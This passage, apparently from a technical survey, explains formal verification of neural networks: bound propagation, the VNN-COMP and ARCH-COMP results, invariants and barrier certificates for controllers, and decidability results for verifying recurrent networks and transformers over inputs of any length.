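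Mirman and colleagues say their result shows that "non-trivial datasets can not be classified by interval-provable networks", but the theorem for deep networks is narrower than that. Earlier work they cite proved that, for any continuous function, some network approximates it and has nearly exact interval bounds. Therefore, for any given radius below 1, some network passes the three-point test with intervals alone, but no single network passes at every radius below 1.

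The theorems also apply only to plain intervals. In the three-point example, the linear relaxation gives the exact bound f ≥ 1 − r. Intervals give the same bound if the range is split at 0, because one of the two units is then off in each half.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Mirman and colleagues report that, for networks trained in the ordinary way, verifiers could prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images that resisted attack. Developers can raise this percentage by including the verifier's bound in the loss that training minimises. The resulting network may make more mistakes on ordinary images, but verifiers can prove robustness for a larger share of its correct answers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust.

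According to Mirman and colleagues, the best certified accuracy in 2021 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 60.5%, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the images correctly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer network that classifies 83.5% of the images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each colour value can change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network with the same design classifies 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

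Some of the gap may reflect the verifier's limits rather than the network's. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images across six networks, which used about 35 days of computing. The timeouts also make it hard to say which network is better. At 2 steps, a wider version of the first network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If all those images were robust, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, 74.6% against 72.6%.

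### Inputs without limits

So far every input has had a smallest and a largest value, but some proofs work without those limits. For example, the two-unit network satisfies y ≥ 0 on the whole plane. On the path where both units are on, the conditions are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Adding them gives 2x₁ ≥ 0, and 2x₁ is the output on this path. The other three paths are just as easy to check, and no step uses the edges of the square.

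This property is so simple that intervals with infinite endpoints can prove it too, since ReLU outputs are never negative. A better test is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

which equals 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. The output never exceeds 1 for any real x, and checking three feasible paths proves this. Intervals give nothing useful, because both ReLU outputs can be arbitrarily large and the method does not track that they grow together.

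The linear relaxation needs a finite range for z, because its upper line joins the two ends of the graph over that range. Choosing a very wide range does not help much. If z can be anywhere between minus a million and a million, the line is 0.5z + 500,000, which is a valid upper bound but far above the graph near z = 0. The mixed-integer encoding also needs finite limits, because l and u appear in its inequalities.

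Methods that fix the state of each unit can handle unbounded real inputs, but the bounding methods that make large networks manageable generally need a box, meaning a lower and upper limit on each input. This requirement is rarely a serious restriction for sensors and images, whose values have physical limits.

### The annual competition

The best public evidence of what these tools can do comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property with its input set, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, which count equally towards the final score. The time limits in each benchmark normally total no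 more than six hours.

In 2025 alpha-beta-CROWN came first. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. This left 124 instances, or 4.6%, undecided. All but one of those came from three image benchmarks. Some results from both tracks of that year show how uneven the difficulty is:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
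|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifier) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

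Verification tools have made progress on ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues' original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds per instance, and in 2025 three tools settled every instance, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

The overall rate of 95% is less informative because it depends on which instances people submit. SafeNLP accounts for 40% of the regular track and is easy because its network is tiny. Other benchmarks are deliberately hard. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes images that basic CROWN bounds could already verify, so the tool's success rate on a random sample of images would probably be higher than 129 in 200.

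Parameter counts can also be misleading. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the first layer's sums unchanged. Another benchmark tests whether a robot's image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a 4,000th of a degree. The tool settled 99 of those 100 instances, but a proof over such a small region gives little assurance about a robot that drives around a room.

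The 2026 edition, held in July, had thirteen tools and a larger regular track of 3,373 instances. According to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples; the organisers counted one further answer as incorrect. The tool left 209 instances (6.2%) without a correct answer. This share is higher than in the 2025 regular track, but the participating teams, who vote on which benchmarks the track includes, had added several harder ones, including the vision transformers. Across both tracks in 2025, the tool left 267 of 3,448 instances (7.7%) undecided. The two sets of instances were not identical, so the comparison suggests modest progress at most.

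SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry in 2026, runs a standard attack, then tries CROWN bounds, and stops if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs. Its lack of branch and bound probably explains much of the shortfall in proofs, although it also ran without a graphics processor. Most violations in these benchmarks are therefore easy to find, while proving that none exists takes more computation.

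Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances with no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Writing a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to, which makes it more important to check verifiers' answers independently.

The competition also adopted a more expressive format for properties in 2026. The old format could not describe two runs of the same network. To check, for example, that raising one input never lowers the output, benchmark designers had to build the comparison into the network itself. They can state such properties directly in the new format, and the extended track included a benchmark of this kind for ACAS Xu. Other benchmarks involve verifying controllers and safety certificates over a range of physical states, which is a step towards guarantees about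 longer runs.

### The distance to language models

The two vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models, but they are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They classify only about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values using quantities computed from the input, with a simpler operation that is linear after training. Even so, when each colour value could change by up to 1/255 of its range, the best tool in 2025 left 75 of 200 instances undecided with 100 seconds per image. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 90,000 times as large as the larger of the two transformers.

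Size is only part of what makes language models hard to verify. VGG-16 has about as many parameters as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but its ReLUs and max pooling are much easier to enclose than attention. A language model may also have dozens of attention layers, and the error from relaxing one can grow in the next. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen that aims to develop relaxations for large GPT models, but no benchmark in the 2026 competition tested a model of that kind.

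SafeNLP deals with language, but the verifier analyses only the small classifier, not the model that produces the embeddings. In 2025 alpha-beta-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 instances and found counterexamples to the other 647, so most of the boxes contained at least one point that the classifier gets wrong. Because of the embedding gap, those points may not correspond to any real sentence.

A proof about a complete language model would also have to deal with repeated runs of the network. Each classifier instance in these benchmarks concerns a single run on an input of fixed size, but a chatbot's network runs once for every token. Bounding the scores for the first token over a small box around one prompt would therefore cover only the first step of one conversation.

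## Extending a guarantee from a fixed number of steps to all time

Unlike an image classifier's output, a controller's output affects its next input. When a network steers a robot, for example, each action changes the position the network receives next. Proving that the network acts acceptably for every input in a box is therefore not enough to guarantee its later actions, because the first action may take the robot out of the box.

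Take a robot that follows a line along a corridor, with one wall 1 metre to the left of the line and another 3 metres to the right. Its position x is its distance from the line in metres, counted as positive to the right, so the safe positions run from −1 to 3. At each step, a network with two ReLU units reads x and chooses a sideways move u:

u = 1.5 ReLU(−x) − 1.5 ReLU(x), next position = x + u

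The second equation is the environment model, which describes how the world responds to the network's output. On both sides of the line, u equals −1.5x, so the next position is −0.5x. The robot overshoots the line at each step but ends up half as far from it. Suppose it starts within 0.4 metres of the line.

### Unrolling the loop

Bounded model checking works here as it did for the three-bit counter, with a copy of the network and the environment model for each step. Unrolling a controller with 300 ReLUs for 50 steps therefore produces a problem with 15,000 ReLUs.

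A verifier can also work forward one step at a time. It computes the set of all states the system can reach after one step, checks that the set contains no unsafe state, and uses it as the starting set for the next step. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, computed these sets exactly for three controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), each for a system with only two state variables. Their method cuts the current set into polygons on which the network is linear. A linear formula turns a polygon into another polygon, so the method only has to compute where the corners go.

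One of the controllers balances a pendulum. The pendulum starts with its angle and angular velocity both between −0.35 and 0.35, and both must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with Reluplex, giving each an hour per controller:

| Controller | Steps checked with exact reachable sets | Steps checked with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (violation found at the last step) | 2 |
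| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

Reluplex had to start again for each additional step, whereas the new method reused its earlier results. A 50-step check of the pendulum would have correctly reported no violation, but step 51 was unsafe. The quadcopter and the satellite may have similar violations after steps 25 and 13, respectively.

### How overestimates grow

Exact reachable sets become too complicated as the number of state variables rises, so most tools enclose them in simpler, larger sets. In a loop, each step then starts from a set that is already too large.

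With plain intervals, this can go wrong quickly. For x between −0.4 and 0.4, the robot's network outputs a move between −0.6 and 0.6. Adding the two ranges puts the next position between −1 and 1, although it actually lies between −0.2 and 0.2, because the intervals do not record that the robot moves left only when it is to the right of the line. The following step gives −2.5 to 2.5, which includes positions beyond the left wall, so the verifier raises a false alarm. The computed range grows by a factor of 2.5 at every step while the true range halves. After ten steps, the computed range extends 3.8 kilometres from the line, but the robot is within 0.4 millimetres of it.

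Better tools slow this growth by tracking some of the relationship between the state and the action. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. Every benchmark has a fixed duration, from 0.4 seconds for one test of a double pendulum to 40 seconds for a docking spacecraft. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs.

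Two benchmarks remained unresolved for the full set of starting states. In the docking benchmark, simulated runs look stable, but the set that the tool CORA computes "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, proved the property only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the property itself, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. The other benchmark is a pole balanced on a cart. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second benchmark has 500 steps, each of which can add to the overestimate. CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40% of the original.

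Splitting the starting set helps but takes more computing time. To prove a property of a quadrotor over five seconds, the tool CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. Training the controller on whole sets of states can also help. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA verified a controller trained this way in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for one trained in the ordinary way. The 2026 tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, though JuliaReach was several times faster on some of them.

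Even complete success on these benchmarks would give guarantees lasting seconds. A driver needs cruise control to be safe however long the trip is.

### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. From every state in the set, one step leads to a state that is also in the set.

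The system starts inside the set and no step can take it out, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the robot, the positions from −1 to 2 form such a set. They include all the starting positions and none beyond a wall. If x is between −1 and 2, the next position, −0.5x, is between −1 and 0.5. This proves that the robot never hits a wall.

The third condition concerns a single step, so the methods of the previous section can check it. Overestimates no longer accumulate, because the check always starts from the invariant and not from an earlier result. A set with some slack is easier to prove invariant. The positions from −0.8 to 1.2 also meet all three conditions, and their true successors lie between −0.6 and 0.4. If a verifier cuts this set into ten strips, each 0.2 metres wide, plain intervals put every successor between −0.8 and 0.6, which is still inside the set. For the set from −1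 to 2, no number of strips is enough, because the robot moves from 2 exactly to the edge at −1, so any overestimate there falls outside the set.

A step-by-step search sometimes finds an invariant by accident. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that if the states reachable after one step all lie inside a safe starting set, that set is an invariant and the proof covers all time. The robot meets this condition, since it moves from within 0.4 metres of the line to within 0.2. None of their three experiments found an invariant this way. Usually someone has to find a suitable set, which is the difficult part.

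### k-induction

The set of all safe positions, from −1 to 3, fails the third condition for an invariant because a robot at 2.5 moves to −1.25, beyond the left wall. But the robot could reach 2.5 only from −5, which is already unsafe, so this failure can never occur in a run that has been safe so far.

k-induction makes use of that history. It requires two proofs:

- From every starting state, the first k states are safe. Bounded model checking can establish this.
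- Whenever k consecutive states are safe, the next one is safe too.

For the robot, k = 2 is enough. The starting position is within 0.4 metres of the line and the next is within 0.2, so both are safe. Now suppose that two consecutive positions, x and −0.5x, are safe. Both are then at least −1, so x is between −1 and 2. The third position, 0.25x, is therefore between −0.25 and 0.5, which is also safe. This proves the property for all time without requiring anyone to find the smaller set from −1 to 2.

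One drawback of k-induction is that the verifier must reason about k copies of the network at once. k-induction can also fail for every k even when a simple invariant exists. Suppose a system doubles x at each step, starts at exactly 0, and is safe as long as x is at most 1. It stays at 0 forever, so the single state 0 is an invariant. But a run from 0.0015 would have ten safe states followed by an unsafe one, so k-induction fails for k = 10, and a smaller starting value makes it fail for any larger k. k-induction cannot rule out these values, even though the system never reaches them.

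### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a function B, which is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. The three conditions become inequalities. B must be at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and if B is at most 0 now, it must be at most 0 after the next step. (For systems that change continuously, the last condition limits how fast B can rise.)

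For the robot, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. It is at most −0.6 at the starting positions and positive beyond either wall. If |x| is at most 1, the next value of B is 0.5|x| − 1, which is at most −0.5.

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with two ReLUs can compute this certificate. When a system has several variables and nobody can guess a formula, researchers train a network to be the certificate and then try to prove that it satisfies the inequalities. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this for nine control tasks. Its network estimates the worst value a safety constraint will ever take once the system starts from a given state. A value of 0 or less should mean the system will always be safe.

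Training on sampled states leaves errors. In one task with two state variables, the region that the network first marked as safe was larger than the true safe region. Yang and colleagues therefore search for counterexamples with a fast gradient-based method and retrain the network on them. When this search finds almost no new counterexamples, they use a mixed-integer program to search the entire bounded state space. The program either finds a counterexample, which they use for further training, or proves that none exists. The process eventually produced a proven certificate for each of the nine tasks.

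The proof covers only the second and third conditions for an invariant, so the user has to check the first, that the system's starting state lies in the region. An empty region would meet both proven conditions, and repeated retraining tends to shrink the region. In some experiments it disappeared, so Yang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that favors a larger region.

The computation needed for the proof usually grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Checking a fairly small network for a system with four variables could take more than two hours. The nine tasks, which have two to six variables, became the *cersyve* benchmark in the annual verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics so that a tool can treat them as one network, and that its input set is the whole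 bounded state space instead of a small box around one point. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also identifies the proof as the main computational bottleneck for learned certificates. It replaces exact solvers with linear bounds like those of CROWN. The method can therefore handle larger networks, but it may fail to prove that a valid certificate is valid.

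### Reusing a proof about safe actions

Engineers often know which actions are safe in a physical system before anyone trains a network to control it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that uses this knowledge. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are allowed in each state. A proof, written in a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, establishes that every controller that obeys the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof also supplies an invariant, and VerSAILLE then checks whether the network chooses an allowed action in every state of that invariant. If it does, the guarantee for unlimited time applies to the network.

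For the robot, the envelope could allow any move that ends between −1 and 2. The network's moves satisfy this condition at every position in that range. If the network is retrained, only the check of its actions has to be repeated.

In a car with cruise control, the envelope always allows full braking, but it allows other accelerations only when distance and speed meet certain conditions. Such conditions usually contain products of variables, while most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic. It replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear pieces, passes the resulting problems to an existing verifier, and checks any counterexample against the original conditions.

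In their main test, Teuber and colleagues used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. They checked eight of these networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, at height differences of up to 8,000 feet. They proved that the two networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe for unlimited time, and each proof took roughly 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network changes its instruction from climb to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

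The positive results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search of encounters with climbing or descending aircraft found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks too. Still, a network with 270 ReLUs is large for a guarantee over unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues know of no comparable work that went beyond 30 units.

### When the environment model is wrong

All these proofs assume that the environment model is correct. If the corridor floor is slippery and the robot moves 40% further than the network intends, its next position is x − 2.1x = −1.1x, so it swings further from the line at every step. Starting from 0.4, it passes the left wall on the eleventh step. The proof that it never hits a wall is still valid, but only for a floor on which the robot moves exactly as far as the network intends.

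A model that allows for some error is safer. Suppose the robot may travel anywhere from 0% to 133% of the intended distance, and the percentage can change at each step. The certificate |x| − 1 still works, because a robot within 1 metre of the line stays within 1 metre after any such move. The invariant from −1 to 2 fails, because a robot at 2 that moves even slightly too far hits the left wall. Two proofs of the same property can therefore differ greatly in how much model error they allow.

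The 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues includes examples of this dependence. One benchmark uses a smaller version of the climb-and-descend networks. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that the aircraft avoids a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the middle of the allowed accelerations, but finds a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. In another benchmark, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time, assuming the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous updates, under which the same controller fails.

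### A language model as the controller

If the environment has a manageable finite number of states, a verifier does not need to look inside the controller at all. It can run the controller once in each state that the system can reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to language models. Their environment model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions and the probability of each next state after each action. Their tool works as follows:

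1. Describe the starting state in a prompt and ask the language model for an action.
2. Look up every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Pass the resulting graph to Storm, a program that computes the exact probability of ever reaching a bad state.

The guarantee has no step limit. Gross and colleagues give the language model only the current state and fix its random seeds, so it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. One query per state therefore determines its behaviour at every step. The method also works for a model of any size, since it treats the model as a black box.

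In one test, the model has to cross a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of them holes, and slips sideways on two moves out of three. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral, satisfied the safety property with a probability of 0, but it could reach only four squares, none of them the goal. This is consistent with a policy of always choosing "up", which keeps the player on the top row.

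All five were small open models, so these scores are weak evidence about more capable ones. The running times are more informative. One model that writes out its reasoning took more than four hours to cover 17 states of the frozen lake, and it had not finished after five hours on a stock-trading game in which another model reached 691 states.

Giving the agent memory would make the number of states far larger. An agent that reads its full history may act differently on the same square depending on how it got there, so each history counts as a separate state. A move on the ice has up to three outcomes, so there can be up to 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, histories after 30 moves. At one query per second, checking them all would take 6.5 million years. If the history can grow forever, the number of states is infinite.

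Open-ended tools also leave the verifier without an environment model. When an agent searches the web or runs a command, nobody can list every possible result or give each one a probability. One way around this is to enforce the invariant outside the language model. Yang and colleagues describe a filter for controllers that allows an action only if the next state stays in the proven region, and otherwise substitutes a safe backup action. Similarly, an ordinary program could sit between an agent and its files and block every deletion outside one folder. If the agent has no other way to delete files, it can't delete any outside that folder, no matter how many steps it takes or what the model writes.

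Such a filter needs a reliable test for each action, and nobody has one for a property such as never giving harmful advice. Assuming that a tool can return any text would be sound, but a proof would then have to show that the model responds acceptably to every possible text.

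## Text inputs of any length

No box can contain every text an agent might receive, because a box fixes the number of inputs and a text can always have one more token. A verifier has to determine whether any text, of any length, makes the network violate the property. This problem is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on the network's architecture and the precision of its arithmetic.

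### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network processes a text one token at a time, updating a list of numbers called the hidden state by the same rule after each token. A long text is therefore like a long run of a controller, and an inductive invariant can cover texts of every length. Suppose the state is a single number h that starts at 0, and each token changes it to ReLU(0.5h + x), where x is 1 for some tokens and 0 for the rest. If h is at most 2, its next value is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so h never exceeds 2 on any text.

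*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), explains a theorem about networks with ReLU units in the hidden state, a sigmoid output (a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), fractions as weights, and exact arithmetic. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some text gets an output of at least 0.5, so no algorithm can always find either a proof that no text does or a counterexample.

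The proof relies on a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Each domino in a set has one string of binary digits on top and another on the bottom. The player may use each domino any number of times and wins by laying out a sequence in which the top and bottom rows spell the same string. Take these two dominoes:

- A has 110 on top and 1 on the bottom.
- B has 1 on top and 101 on the bottom.

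Playing A and then B gives 1101 in both rows. Some sets of dominoes have no solution, and no algorithm can identify all of them.

A recurrent network whose tokens are the names of dominoes can check a proposed solution. It stores each row as a number between 0 and 1. To append a digit, it halves the number and adds half the digit, so appending 110 to an empty row gives 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375.

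| Token read | Top row | Stored as | Bottom row | Stored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | 0 | empty | 0 |
| A | 110 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1101 | 0.6875 | 1101 | 0.6875 |

If every string on the dominoes begins with 1, the two numbers are equal exactly when the two rows are. Bollig then turns equality into a threshold using p = ½t + ½(1 − b), where t and b are the two numbers. This p is ½ only when t = b, and the product p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of ¼ only at p = ½, so the network can test for equality by checking whether the product is at least ¼. No algorithm can always tell whether some text passes this test, because such an algorithm would also solve every domino puzzle, which is impossible.

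Questions about a recurrent language model's responses can be undecidable too. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) showed that no algorithm can find the most probable text for every recurrent model with one layer of ReLU units and a softmax output. The problem is decidable for models whose probabilities over all finite texts add up to 1, but the most probable text can be longer than any computable bound.

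These constructions use numbers with unlimited precision. The domino network needs one binary digit for every digit in a row, so a thousand dominoes can take thousands of digits. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each is then a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. If any text leads to a violation, so does one with fewer tokens than there are states, because a shortest route to a violation never visits a state twice.

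This makes the problem decidable, though often only in principle. A computer can check all of the about 4.3 billion combinations of two 16-bit numbers, but a thousand such numbers have about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ combinations, which is too many to check.

### Transformers with unlimited precision

The information a transformer stores grows with the text instead of being compressed into a state of fixed size, and attention lets each position draw directly on many others. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether an algorithm can determine if a given transformer encoder accepts at least one text. An encoder reads a whole text and returns one verdict. Many verification tasks reduce to this question. For example, to prove that a filter never accepts a message in which a keyword lacks its required value, one searches for a message with this fault that the filter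 accepts.

Theorists often replace softmax, which gives every token some weight, with hard attention, which gives weight only to the tokens with the highest score. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among tied tokens, while unique-hard attention gives it all to either the leftmost or the rightmost one. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) gives a theorem for average-hard attention, and Bergsträßer and colleagues give one for unique-hard attention. The table lists what each theorem covers.

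| Transformer | Limit on numbers or text | Does some algorithm always settle whether any text is accepted? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-hard attention, with position codes that include i and 0 + 1 + … + i | None, or bits that grow with the logarithm of the text's length | No | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Average-hard attention, no position codes | None | No | *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* |
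| Unique-hard attention, no position codes, masking allowed | None needed | Yes, but the problem is EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Softmax or average-hard attention, position codes that repeat | Fixed number of bits | Yes, in NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| As above, with any position codes | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
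| Any encoder that a computer can run | Texts of at most n tokens | Yes | Sälzer and colleagues |

NEXPTIME contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time exponential in the problem's size. EXPSPACE contains problems a computer can solve with exponentially large memory. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class.

Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability using a tiling problem. A text lists tiles row by row, with one tile in the top row, two in the next, and so on. Rules state which tiles may sit side by side or one above the other, and no algorithm can decide in general whether any finite arrangement with a given first and last tile follows them. An attention head can check the vertical rule because it can compute the position of the tile below. If the rows are numbered from 0, the tile directly below one in row i comes i + 1 places later in the text. The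 transformer accepts exactly the texts that describe a correct arrangement.

Without position codes, an average-hard transformer that can attend to the whole text cannot detect the order of the tokens, but it can count them. One such transformer accepts a text if the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's. It accepts "aaabb", for example, since 9 = 2 × 4 + 1. In general, whether such a transformer accepts at least one text amounts to whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is also undecidable.

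Averaging over n tokens can produce fractions such as 1/n, which need more digits as the text grows. Unique-hard attention avoids this by copying one token's values instead of averaging. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that with unique-hard attention, the number of digits needed depends only on the transformer and not on the text.

Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the problem is undecidable for softmax with unlimited precision. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, Sälzer and others proved in 2026 that it is, even without position codes. A model that writes intermediate steps before answering is more powerful still. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can simulate any computer program. The construction imitates a machine with only a few counters, because softmax attention is good at counting tokens. If an idealised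 chatbot can run any program, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will ever write a certain word.

An undecidability theorem rules out a method that always gives an answer, but not methods that often do. One example is verifying programs in C-RASP, a small programming language for the counting operations that softmax transformers can perform. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) cites a proof that this problem is undecidable, yet *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) describes a way to verify the programs automatically with existing model checkers. Such a tool can be useful if its users accept that it may sometimes fail to finish.

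### Transformers with fixed precision

A transformer that computes with a fixed number of bits can make only finitely many distinctions. Sälzer and colleagues use this to show that, if the position codes repeat, every sufficiently long text contains pieces that can be removed without changing whether the transformer accepts it. So if such a transformer accepts any text at all, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. An algorithm can therefore decide whether it accepts any text by trying all texts up to that length.

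This is the kind of small-model theorem that the small-scope hypothesis lacks, but its threshold is far too high to be useful. It also requires that every position can attend to the whole text. Language models usually use masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones, and the shortest accepted text can then be much longer.

Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a transformer that recognises a counter. It accepts only texts that list every four-bit number in order, each followed by a letter and a separator: 0000a#0001b#0010c# and so on up to 1111. At each separator, the transformer uses attention to find the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols. With 20-bit numbers, the shortest accepted text has more than a million blocks, but the transformer is only slightly larger.

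A more elaborate version places many such lists in rows and also checks the symbols in each column. The transformer's size grows polynomially with a number n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion, and for n = 8 it is about 10⁷⁷. If accepting a text counts as a violation, such a transformer has no violations on any prompt short enough to test. The same construction makes it EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether two unique-hard transformers accept the same texts, which someone might want to check after compressing a model.

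These are worst cases that theorists built on purpose. Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether training ever produces such compact transformers. They have not shown that softmax transformers with fixed precision can be as compact as unique-hard transformers, which can recognise everything that the softmax ones can. The theorems therefore show that good behaviour on short texts cannot rule out a failure at some enormous length, but not that a trained model has such a failure.

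### Too many prompts to list

Real language models have a further limit, the context window, which is the largest number of tokens they can read at once. A cap on length makes the problem decidable for any transformer, because a computer could run every permitted text. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

prompts of 100 tokens, which is about the length of a short paragraph. A billion computers that had each tried a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have finished all prompts of up to seven tokens, but not those of eight.

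Sälzer and colleagues prove that capping the length does not remove the difficulty in theory either. For the class of transformers in the first row of the table, finding an accepted text of at most n tokens is NP-complete if running time is measured against n itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in n. As with ReLU networks, a worst-case result does not show how hard a particular model is to check. Even so, proving something about all 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts requires an argument that covers many of them at once.

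### Shorter proofs from understanding the weights

Such arguments can come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues applied it to small transformers that read K numbers and return the largest, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of models from 151 random seeds and tried four values of K.

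An idealised version of the task shows how an explanation can shorten a proof. Suppose K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and running the model on all of them is a valid proof. Now suppose someone discovers that the attention on a number t is proportional to e²ᵗ, and that the score for each answer is the total attention on that number. The hardest inputs for this model contain the largest number once and three copies of the number just below it, such as 10, 9, 9, 9. The ratio of attention on the 10 to total attention on the 9s is e² to 3, or about 7.4 to 3, so the 10 wins with 71% of the attention. Since every other input leaves a wider margin, this one calculation proves that the model is always right.

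The same argument works for up to eight positions and takes no longer to check, even though eight positions allow 2.8 × 10¹⁴ inputs. It correctly fails with nine positions, because eight 9s together get 8 units of attention and outweigh a single 10.

Trained weights follow such a pattern only approximately. Suppose each input number also adds a small error to the scores, in proportion to the attention it gets. With 64 numbers and 64 scores, there are 4,096 possible errors. A short proof can replace them all with the largest, say 0.25. Two scores could then shift by as much as 0.5 relative to each other, which is more than the 0.42 by which the score for 10 exceeds the score for 9 in the hardest case. The short proof therefore cannot cover that input, but a longer proof that uses the actual errors can if those for 9 and 10 are tiny.

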